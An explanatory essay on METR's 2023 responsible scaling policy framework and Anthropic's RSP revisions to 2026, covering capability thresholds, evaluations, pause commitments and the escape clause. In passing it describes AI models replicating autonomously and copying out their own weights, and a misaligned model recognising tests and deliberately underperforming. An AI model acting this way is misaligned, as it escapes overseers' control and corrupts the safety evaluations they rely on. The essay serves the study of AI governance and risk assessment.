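# METR's Key Components of a Responsible Scaling Policy

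## What ARC Evals proposed in 2023 and why

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI developer's statement of which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it would have to stop until those safeguards improve. Stopping can mean withholding a finished model from users, not building a more capable one, or both. "Scaling" here covers training larger models as well as better tools, prompting methods and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), since any of these can make a model more capable.

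The idea comes from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that took the name METR in December 2023. In September 2023, it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, but had announced plans to become independent. That month it published a guide to the key components of an RSP, with sample wording, and a companion post, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which summarises the same components. This account follows the companion post because the longer guide was not available.

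ARC Evals wanted a developer to cover five things:

- Limits: the developer names the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, or quite possibly unsafe.
- Protections: it states which of its current safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: it sets out the procedures by which it will promptly catch early warning signs of those capabilities.
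- Response: if a model goes past a limit and safeguards cannot catch up quickly, the developer is prepared to pause further capability improvements and to treat the dangerous model with enough caution.
- Accountability: it explains how it will make sure it keeps its commitments, how outsiders can check and criticise, and how it will avoid rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

METR's post gives the example of a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through making a bioweapon. The developer would need a very reliable way to stop users from getting that help, and security good enough to prevent anyone from stealing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer cannot stop the misuse, it may not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot secure the weights, it must protect them as well as it can and build no more models of that kind until its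 security improves. A developer that meets both requirements may continue, which matters because the same model would probably be useful for medical research.

### Origins

ARC Evals had been consulting with several parties about responsible scaling policies (RSPs) before it published anything about them. In its post, it credited Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of the intellectual content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and disclosed this when he wrote in favour of RSPs that autumn.

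Anthropic was also the first company with a policy, publishing its RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals' post of 26 September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, tiers of required safeguards loosely modelled on the rules for handling dangerous biological material. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its expertise on evaluating autonomous capabilities and for "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired the company's approach. ARC Evals had therefore influenced Anthropic through private consultation before publishing its post, which described in general terms an approach that Anthropic had already adopted. Politicians had started using the phrase too, and ARC Evals could point to a California state senator's press release and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary.

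### The argument

In 2023, some people thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium. Others thought it was too early to worry, and that developers had to build more advanced systems to understand the threat at all. Nobody expected this disagreement to be settled soon, but ARC Evals reasoned that both camps could accept a rule that halts development if tests reveal dangerous capabilities and otherwise lets it continue. Both could accept it because the worried camp expected the rule to halt development soon, while the other expected it to interfere little. *The current state of RSPs* makes a similar argument more than a year later, that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on what to do about a particular sign.

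All of this depends on the tests, and METR states the condition explicitly: "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" A test that misses a dangerous capability lets scaling continue while the model appears safe, and one that repeatedly raises false alarms halts harmless work and loses the support of sceptics. ARC Evals admitted that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of avoiding both errors. Critics said that a promise to respond to risks is in practice a promise to respond to the risks that testers notice, and that a model can pass every test anyone has thought of and still be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw. Christiano agreed that unknown dangers were a valid worry, but thought a test regime had to return the answer "unsafe" in more than 90% of the cases where things really were unsafe, not certify models as safe.

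Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes a difficulty that emerged later, a "grey zone" in which a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This poses a problem for the 2023 argument, which depends on test results that both camps would recognise as a reason to stop.

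ARC Evals also thought that specific commitments would help a company decide what to work on, since general principles of caution don't establish which safeguard comes first. To write an RSP, a developer has to decide which capabilities its present safeguards could not contain and what improvements it would need. It can then work out which tests and protections are most urgent. The policy makes further scaling depend on the success of security work and alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), but does not replace that work.

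ARC Evals' remaining argument was that these policies could inform later regulation. It hoped that within a few months more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy, that outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and that the companies would learn by running the tests. Regulators could then draw on the tested practices and hire the people who had run them, and would probably require more than companies had asked of themselves.

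In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards and posted as simeon_c (2023), thought this was the wrong way round. Campos expected that policymakers would struggle to tell an ambitious RSP from a weak one, because the policies do not quantify the details that separate them, and that companies would push for the weak one. Campos also doubted that a poor first version would improve in time, since aviation had taken decades, and many crashes, to raise its standards. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied under the post that having RSPs in law would make better laws easier to pass, and that AI's growing economic weight would keep creating chances to legislate. Both thought existing RSPs were insufficient, but they disagreed about whether legislators would have time to improve a weak first law before dangerous systems arrived.

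### The revision of 26 October 2023

A month after publication, ARC Evals rewrote parts of the post but left the five components unchanged. The original had presented RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who were unworried, and as one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major catastrophes. The edited version instead claimed "broad appeal" and a significant reduction in risk compared with "business as usual". ARC Evals added that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". The original had also described adopting an RSP as a reliable signal that a developer *will in fact* notice danger and react, whereas the edited version said it should "ideally" signal how likely the developer is to do so. The edit also added the parenthesis about accurate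 evaluations to the summary of the argument.

METR explains the reason in a footnote. Readers had worried about two misreadings: that RSPs were a good substitute for regulation, and that conditional pauses were a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one globally and reliably. The footnote names no critics, but several had made these points in the preceding weeks. Akash Wasil complained that ARC Evals' presentation made supporters of a moratorium look unrealistic, and would have been more sympathetic to RSPs offered as a stopgap while governments prepared something stronger. Connor Leahy and Gabe attacked the phrase "pragmatic middle ground". They argued that people who privately wanted AI progress to stop were lying by endorsing RSPs in public, and that companies were using these endorsements against anyone who asked for a halt. One reply to their post argued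 by analogy that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20.

Campos's critique, which appeared late on 25 October, matches the edit most closely. Campos asked for an early disclaimer that RSPs were not a recommendation for public policy, and for a pointer to measures that would be sufficient. Karnofsky later told Campos that the edits went "in this direction", but they only partly met Campos's requests. ARC Evals was now clear about regulation, but it said that views on an immediate pause varied within the organisation, and linked to the personal views of Christiano and of Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals.

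### Christiano's estimate and the dispute over the name

Leahy and Gabe had singled out Christiano's silence on a pause. On the same forum that day, Christiano wrote that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce risk more than RSPs could, but that it would be costly and politically difficult and should not be the only option considered. Christiano also wrote that a very good RSP, effectively implemented, might cut risk tenfold.

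One reader objected to Christiano's tenfold figure, arguing that how AI turns out depends largely on how hard alignment is. If the problem is very hard, a pause of a few years will not solve it, even if perfect tests trigger the pause, and the risk falls by much less than tenfold. The reader guessed a factor of about 1.15, then raised it to 1.25 after someone pointed out how large the effects of national policy can be. A factor of 1.25 would remove a fifth of the risk, while Christiano's would remove nine tenths. Other estimates fell in between. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 dialogue between Habryka and Greenblatt, one of the two said that fivefold seemed "pretty doable".

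Christiano answered that a very good RSP would impose a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely hard, and that an industry worth trillions of dollars, halted for years, would put vastly more effort into the problem than it does in normal times. Christiano expected a warning to come before a catastrophe, so the main worry was whether developers and governments would act on it. The estimate also assumed international coordination to regulate AI, which Christiano was "absolutely imagining", with export controls on countries that stayed outside. It did not cover the risk that humanity would mishandle rapid technological change in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia. Christiano had elsewhere put that risk at 15% and did not think an RSP could address it. The tenfold cut is therefore one informed person's judgement about a well-regulated world, and it does not apply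 to any company's voluntary policy.

Christiano saw a problem with the word "responsible". A company that cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 1% has achieved a great deal, but people could reasonably object to calling the remaining 1% responsible. Christiano liked that developers would have to publicly defend the claim to be responsible, but disliked any false sense of security it might give, and concluded that the name might be wrong. Campos was harsher, and suggested calling any policy that cannot rule out a 1% risk of extinction "catastrophic scaling", with "Voluntary Safety Commitments" as the serious alternative. Some critics objected more to "scaling", because it presupposes that scaling will continue.

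A distinctive term still has some merit. Defenders of the label "responsible scaling policy" wanted to distinguish these policies from voluntary safety commitments in general, because a company can make commitments about incident reports or security spending without naming a capability it is not ready for. Such company policies are now usually called "frontier safety frameworks", a name that doesn't imply that the policies are responsible.

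### Karnofsky's account of the goals

By 2026 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic and had led a rewrite of its RSP that removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. When explaining the change, Karnofsky listed three goals behind the 2023 proposal and noted that this was a personal recollection, not METR's account.

One aim was to create a "forcing function", a public target that a company would be embarrassed to miss, so that it would work urgently on safeguards. Karnofsky counts Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse) as a partial success, and believes the company would not have reached the same standard without something like the RSP. The record on security is more mixed. The policy drew effort towards protecting model weights, and perhaps away from duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of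 attack.

Another goal was to provide a testbed for regulation. Karnofsky finds that a requirement to have such a policy makes up a good part of the most promising legislation, but that nothing close to passing would compel specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. The last goal was to build common knowledge about AI risks. Karnofsky sees some success there, since companies have acknowledged greater risk as their models improved on capability tests and have spent more on safeguards. He helped design and then revise the framework he is judging, though he includes failures that an advocate might have left out.

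Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause, without regulation behind it, was never a core goal, but this is disputed. The 2023 post gives his claim some support, since it already included an escape clause for developers who feared that less careful competitors would pull ahead. Karnofsky also concedes that many people took Anthropic's RSP for a firm promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the RSP an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it.

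In October 2023, Karnofsky praised RSPs as a chance for wide agreement that "pausing under certain conditions would be good", which could mean a pause by companies or, later, one required by law. But ARC Evals had told supporters of a moratorium to expect development to halt if dangerous capabilities appeared. If no company was ever likely to halt on its own, the value of RSPs to those supporters depended almost entirely on governments.

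## Limits, protections and evaluation

Limits, protections and evaluation are not much use alone. A limit, which most company policies now call a capability threshold, cannot stop a developer if no test can detect when a model has reached it, and a test score has no consequences until someone decides which score is too high. Limits also depend on protections, because better security can let a developer safely hold a more capable model. The same capability may therefore be past one company's limit and within another's.

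### The two examples of 2023

METR's bioweapons example treats misuse as a reason not to deploy a model, and weak security as a reason not to build more. A terrorist using the developer's product would have to get past its refusals and monitoring, and the developer can prevent this kind of misuse by withholding the product. But someone who steals the weights can run the model without those safeguards, even if it was never released. Because the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, METR wanted strong security in place before anyone built such a model. Anthropic (2023) drew the same distinction in version 1.0 of its RSP, between "deployment risks", which come from use, and "containment risks", which come from merely possessing the model.

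The other example is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. ARC Evals worried about computer worms that could trick people as well as exploit software flaws. They might grow to millions of copies and be impractical to shut down if even a few people supported them. Refusals and usage monitoring protect the developer's service but don't affect a copy running elsewhere. Security is therefore the first priority, and it must protect against the model as well as thieves, because the model might copy out its own weights.

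ARC Evals thought that confidence in alignment might eventually provide some of this protection, if society could rely on many capable AI systems to keep each other in check. Until then, a developer that found a model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) before its security was ready would confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause development, or both.

The post also mentions capabilities for which no adequate protection was in sight, such as the potential to cause human extinction or the ability to automate AI research, which could quickly bring that potential closer. ARC Evals suggested that an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause in response to such capabilities. Automated AI research became the most contested threshold of 2026.

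### How Anthropic built its safety levels

Anthropic's 2023 policy covered catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lowest of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), ASL-1, was for models that obviously posed no such risk, like a chess program. ASL-2 covered Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, which showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A model needed ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

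ASL-3 security had to make it unlikely that attackers without state backing could steal the model's weights, and expensive for states to do so. Anthropic promised to have this security in place before training an ASL-3 model. It would deploy the model only if world-class experts spent at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject and failed to get seriously useful help.

A model's refusals counted towards the deployment standard but did not affect its classification. A model was classified as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% of its original training could bring out the dangerous ability. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole the model could almost certainly train away its refusals within that budget, so a model that had the dangerous ability was still ASL-3 even if it refused to help.

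A model could also cross a dangerous threshold during training, between one test and the next, so Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed for a sixfold margin between the trigger level and the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model just below the trigger level at one test would still be a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) below the dangerous level at the next. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

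The arithmetic is valid only if Anthropic knew roughly where the dangerous level was. It could not have known this with much confidence, because nobody had yet built a model at that level.

### Turning a limit into a test score

Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service that secretly recorded customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a worm, controlled by a language model, that would spread to poorly defended machines. A third was an ordinary programming task, adding an administrator's page to a widely used piece of web software.

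The model got ten attempts at each task and up to roughly $1,000 of computing per attempt, about the cost of an expert's working day. A single success counted as a pass, because Anthropic expected that a developer could easily raise a 10% success rate much higher. The model reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the five tasks, so one success on each of three tasks could be enough, out of fifty attempts in total.

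This rule is cautious, but it can still miss a model of the kind it was meant to catch. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a task has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it had that rate on all five tasks, it would pass at least three about 77% of the time, so roughly one test in four would miss it.

A model could also pass with abilities well short of full autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Anthropic gave the model a funded cloud account, so it did not have to get past checks against automated sign-ups, and nobody tried to shut it down. The tasks were simpler precursors to ARA, chosen to give warning before a model had the full ability.

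Tests like this go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once models easily pass a fixed set of tasks, evaluators can learn little from it about how far the models are past the alarm threshold.

### Biology and the grey zone

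Karnofsky's "grey zone" arose over biological weapons. The second generation of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep a model under ASL-2 only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show this, so it activated ASL-3 protections without having established that its model was dangerous.

Here the rule worked as a precautionary rule should, because doubt led to more protection. It helped that Anthropic had the protections ready and could afford them. Acting on the same doubt would have been much harder if the only available response had been to stop development.

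A controlled experiment is the obvious way to reduce the doubt. Anthropic had suggested one in 2023, in which people with skills like those of real attackers would work with or without a model. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. (Karnofsky also mentions a randomised trial, but it may be a different one.)

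The result counts against the idea that those models could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. They may still have helped a little, since a trial of this size can easily miss a modest effect. The result appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

A trial with novices bears mainly on the lower of Anthropic's two current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the lower threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, making known kinds of weapon. The higher one concerns well-funded teams developing new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, with the model taking the place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

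Anthropic also no longer claims to know in advance which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In version 3.4 it says it cannot yet give highly specific detail on these evaluations. Its recommendations for the industry no longer rely on fixed ASLs, and instead it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that risk is low. This is more honest about the science, but it loses some of the 2023 idea's appeal, since people can disagree about an argument more easily than about a test score.

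### Automated AI research

Version 3.4 does quantify its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

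Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement, so doubling the rate means achieving that in one year.

This is a demanding standard, quite different from doubling each researcher's output. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which does not grow just because people write code faster. In July, a researcher writing for METR (2026) guessed that the overall gain would reach twofold only when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive.

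In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument on this question in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before AI fully automated it.

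By November, much more evidence was available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

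The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. On Anthropic's illustrative ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.1 would mean an 11-fold improvement in a year, and a factor of 2.9 nearly a 600-fold one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump followed by a return to the old pace could fit the data from public models alone, but this pattern does not fit once Anthropic's unreleased models are added.

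METR's comparison period also differs slightly from the policy's baseline, which is progress without significant AI help. If AI was already contributing substantially by 2025, METR's baseline was too fast and the true factor is higher.

Assessments differed on whether Anthropic had already reached the threshold in the summer. The company's public Risk Report in August said the acceleration was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most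 of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the later findings and thought it looked as if Anthropic had now crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Two days after the filing, Zinner found nothing newer than the August Risk Report on the company's policy page, so version 3.4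 was apparently still in force. Under that version, meeting the threshold calls for a set of company safety plans but no automatic pause.

A developer that waits for proof may act too late, which is a good reason to let expectations count. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and on 2 November Anthropic had admitted that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast, and the filing does not give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects, or name the models involved. An if-then commitment (a promise to have given safeguards in place if a model has a given capability) is harder to enforce when only the developer can see whether the condition has been met.

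### Objections to tests and thresholds

Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but they can't show that it is safe. A model that builds a working worm clearly has that ability, but one that fails may lack it, may have been prompted poorly, or may have refused. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, when it wrote that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what such models can do. It chose to test with the best methods it knew, on versions of the model trained not to refuse, and to leave a safety margin. Christiano also settled for less than proof of safety, replying that the tests only need to catch most truly unsafe cases.

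These measures are reasonable ways to deal with clumsy testing. They work less well if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which Anthropic thought a misaligned ASL-4 model might do. A margin in computing power then gives little protection, because the model's score no longer reflects its ability.

A developer could also train a model to fail the particular biology questions that testers ask while leaving the underlying knowledge in place, or it could change the test. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy gave the company some room to change its tests. If a model set off an alarm, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate, but it could conclude that the tests had been too cautious and, with the board's approval, write new ones before continuing. A developer needs a way to correct bad tests, or it will face the constant false alarms that ARC Evals feared. Still, it is uncomfortable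 that the company with the most to gain from a higher limit decides whether the old one was too low. Secret tasks and outside testers would help, and Anthropic planned to replace any task that had leaked into the training data.

With AI research, the bias could go the other way. Companies train models heavily on tasks with checkable answers because this makes better products, so benchmark scores may rise faster than the models' ability to do open-ended research. METR limited its main finding to well-specified tasks, and Lorica thinks it is unclear how well the result applies to messier work.

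Campos objected that the limits lack a stated level of tolerable risk. In conventional risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept and then works out which safeguards would keep the risk below that level. Anthropic's 2023 policy instead used words such as "unlikely" and "substantially", so careful readers could disagree about whether a model complied.

Campos's point holds even if nobody can calculate these risks well enough for a number to mean much. A company that deploys a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it writes the figure down, and an honest range would at least let others dispute the estimate. A precise figure could give false confidence, however, because it would rest on guesses. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that experts disagreed about which threats were realistic, how large the current risk was and what increase would matter.

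The AI research threshold is numerical, but it measures the speed of progress rather than the chance of harm. METR could therefore judge that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed it while agreeing that their catastrophic risk was low. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. This answers part of Campos's objection, but version 3.4 still does not set a maximum level of risk that applies regardless of the benefits.

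## Response and the commitment to pause

Under METR's response component, a developer whose safeguards fall behind should pause and also treat any dangerous model it already has with caution. Pausing alone would not prevent theft or internal misuse of that model.

People use the word "pause" for several different things:

- Training pause: the developer stops building more capable models but may go on selling the ones it has.
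- Deployment pause: the developer has a finished model and withholds it. A company that keeps a model from the public but lets its own researchers use it has only partly paused.
- General moratorium: every developer stops at once, whatever its tests have found.

Under an RSP, a developer commits only to pausing training or deployment. The pause lasts until safeguards are adequate, so nobody can say in advance how long it will be. Building a missing filter might take weeks, while security against a hostile state's best hackers could take years.

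### The escape clause

A developer that pauses alone may simply hand its lead to someone less careful. METR recognised that RSPs could fail in this way, or even increase risk, and suggested that developers write in some flexibility. Its escape clause has four steps:

1. The developer concludes that the risks from other companies' continued scaling are unacceptably high.
2. It exhausts the other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation.
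3. In some scenarios it may then continue scaling, while working with governments on immediate limits that would apply to every developer, itself included.
4. It tells its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe. It must make clear that the catastrophic risk is immediate and that its own systems contribute to it.

The list of parties the developer must notify does not include the public. Testing and work on safeguards continue as before, and the developer remains accountable for the decision to proceed.

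Suppose a careful developer finds that its newest model can replicate autonomously and that securing the weights will take nine months. A reckless rival is three months behind. If the careful developer pauses, the rival will catch up in three months and could lead for the next six, with worse security.

The clause is hard for a careful developer to invoke. Fear of losing customers is not a sufficient reason, and the developer would have to tell a government that its own product could cause a catastrophe, which no company wants to do. But the developer also has to judge how dangerous its rival is, and Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that companies know little about each other's safeguards, or about models that competitors use only internally. Three months is very little time to exhaust the alternatives, since few legislatures act that fast. The rival may also have an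 escape clause and consider itself the careful developer.

Continuing would also have to lower the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival alone poses a 20% risk of catastrophe and the careful developer would add an independent 5%. If both continue, the total is 1 − (0.80 × 0.95) = 24%. Continuing would bring the total below 20% only if the careful developer's presence at the frontier cut the rival's risk to below about 16%, perhaps by spreading better safety techniques or persuading a government to act.

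Anthropic's second-generation policy had its own version of the clause, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. METR wanted intensive advocacy before a developer decided to continue, whereas Anthropic promised it afterwards. The clause did not apply if Anthropic reached a threshold well ahead of everyone else.

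### The dispute of 2023

People who feared AI disagreed in 2023 about whether to ask for conditional pauses. Hubinger defended them in a post titled "RSPs are pauses done right", and has since said that his case always depended heavily on RSPs turning into regulation. He also took Anthropic's promise to pause seriously. When a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level, and inadequate security alone could trigger a pause.

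Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was among those who wanted direct limits. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls wanting to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and that they should cap the computing power a company could use to train a model. His other direct measures include legal liability for harm, moratoriums on data centres and possibly licensing. These would take effect without anyone first showing that a particular model was dangerous.

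Karnofsky still thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where Anthropic's original policy implied it. He thinks a 2023 pause would have deprived researchers of many chances to study alignment on more capable models and prevented almost no catastrophic risk. Habryka answers that he never thought a short pause would be useful in itself, but would have supported one because it would have made later pauses much more likely. Ideally, he would have halted progress at about the capabilities he expected for early 2027. They therefore disagree less about how dangerous the 2023 models were than about the political question of whether imposing an early limit makes it easier for governments to impose the next one.

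### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the company's promise to pause training or deployment whenever its safeguards fell short, even if it had to pause alone. Karnofsky calls this the biggest change, although he describes the old commitment as "implied".

Anthropic now separates the measures it will pursue regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. It thinks the recommended measures would manage the risks adequately if every company adopted them, but it does not promise to adopt them if others don't.

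A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to develop a way of attacking Anthropic's own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do. Another is to keep a central record of all critical AI development and have AI systems search it for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic will grade its progress in public but does not consider the goals hard commitments. If the company misses one, Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and worse performance reviews, but not a halt to training.

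Appendix A contains the commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors in its Risk Report. It must also describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. Karnofsky sees these commitments mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, and expects them to do little good or harm. He opposed a stronger promise, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were taking some precaution. Such a promise could force the company into a very costly halt that nobody thought was a good idea.

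Mowshowitz concludes that, unless other companies explicitly commit to holding back, Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first, even if the added risk is large. One commenter on Karnofsky's post, who seemed to have inside knowledge of the company but did not speak for it, pointed to the first competitor commitment as a case in which Anthropic might still slow down alone. METR's escape clause required a developer to declare an emergency before continuing, whereas version 3.0 requires Anthropic to explain itself in a report but not to declare that its scaling is unsafe.

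### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky's first argument is that Anthropic could not have met the requirements. People generally understood the higher safety levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leadership thought its models might well need those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet them in time without pausing, "potentially for years", or restricting the models so severely that it had a similar effect. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

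The critics mostly agree on this point. Habryka says he repeatedly told Anthropic staff that the security goal was unachievable, and that almost all of them dismissed the warning. Some told him to defer to the company's security chief.

The second argument is that the commitment to pause made it harder to assess models honestly. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have greatly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. His account is fairly strong evidence because he worked on the assessments and it reflects badly on an arrangement he helped to design.

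Karnofsky also doubts that stopping alone would have much effect on the public or on governments. Because of the "grey zone", Anthropic would probably have to stop before it could convince outsiders that its models were dangerous. It would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He adds that an offer to stop racing is most credible when it comes from the leader, so a company that falls behind may have less influence when it asks everyone to slow down.

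Anthropic could have kept the old policy and waited until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky thought this would be worse, because invoking the clause would cause no real alarm and would teach other companies that they can drop commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. METR took the opposite view in 2023, when the warning to state authorities was supposed to be a serious event.

Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause. He has a private document on the circumstances that might call for one, but has "very low confidence" that he could turn them into a firm rule. One commenter complained that the discussion didn't mention how much money Karnofsky and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood to gain from the company's success.

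### Broken promises and failed commitments

Many of the replies concerned trust. The commenter aysja argued that people had relied on the promise to pause, even making career decisions because of it. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, meaning that it bound the company in advance against later temptation. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state hackers.

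Hubinger says in his defence that he had only explained where the policy drew its lines, and had not promised that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka compares this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. The comparison is apt, because the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause. Karnofsky accepts that the complaints probably have some truth, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it.

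Hardly anyone thinks Anthropic should have kept the commitment just because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks dropping it was right, but still wants the company held to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz takes a similar view and credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the rule.

Aysja made a different objection to Karnofsky's point about pressure, arguing that if the threat of a pause tempts a company to understate risk, there is reason to doubt that the company can govern itself. Aysja added that removing the threat leaves the company free to deploy dangerous models. Karnofsky replied that he had described a psychological pressure, not a failure of governance, and that looser rules are not necessarily more reckless.

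Anthropic's announcement that it had met its AI research threshold is a weak test of this disagreement. The announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction that candour would be easier once the consequences were milder. But Anthropic made it in a securities filing, where it also had legal reasons to be open with investors.

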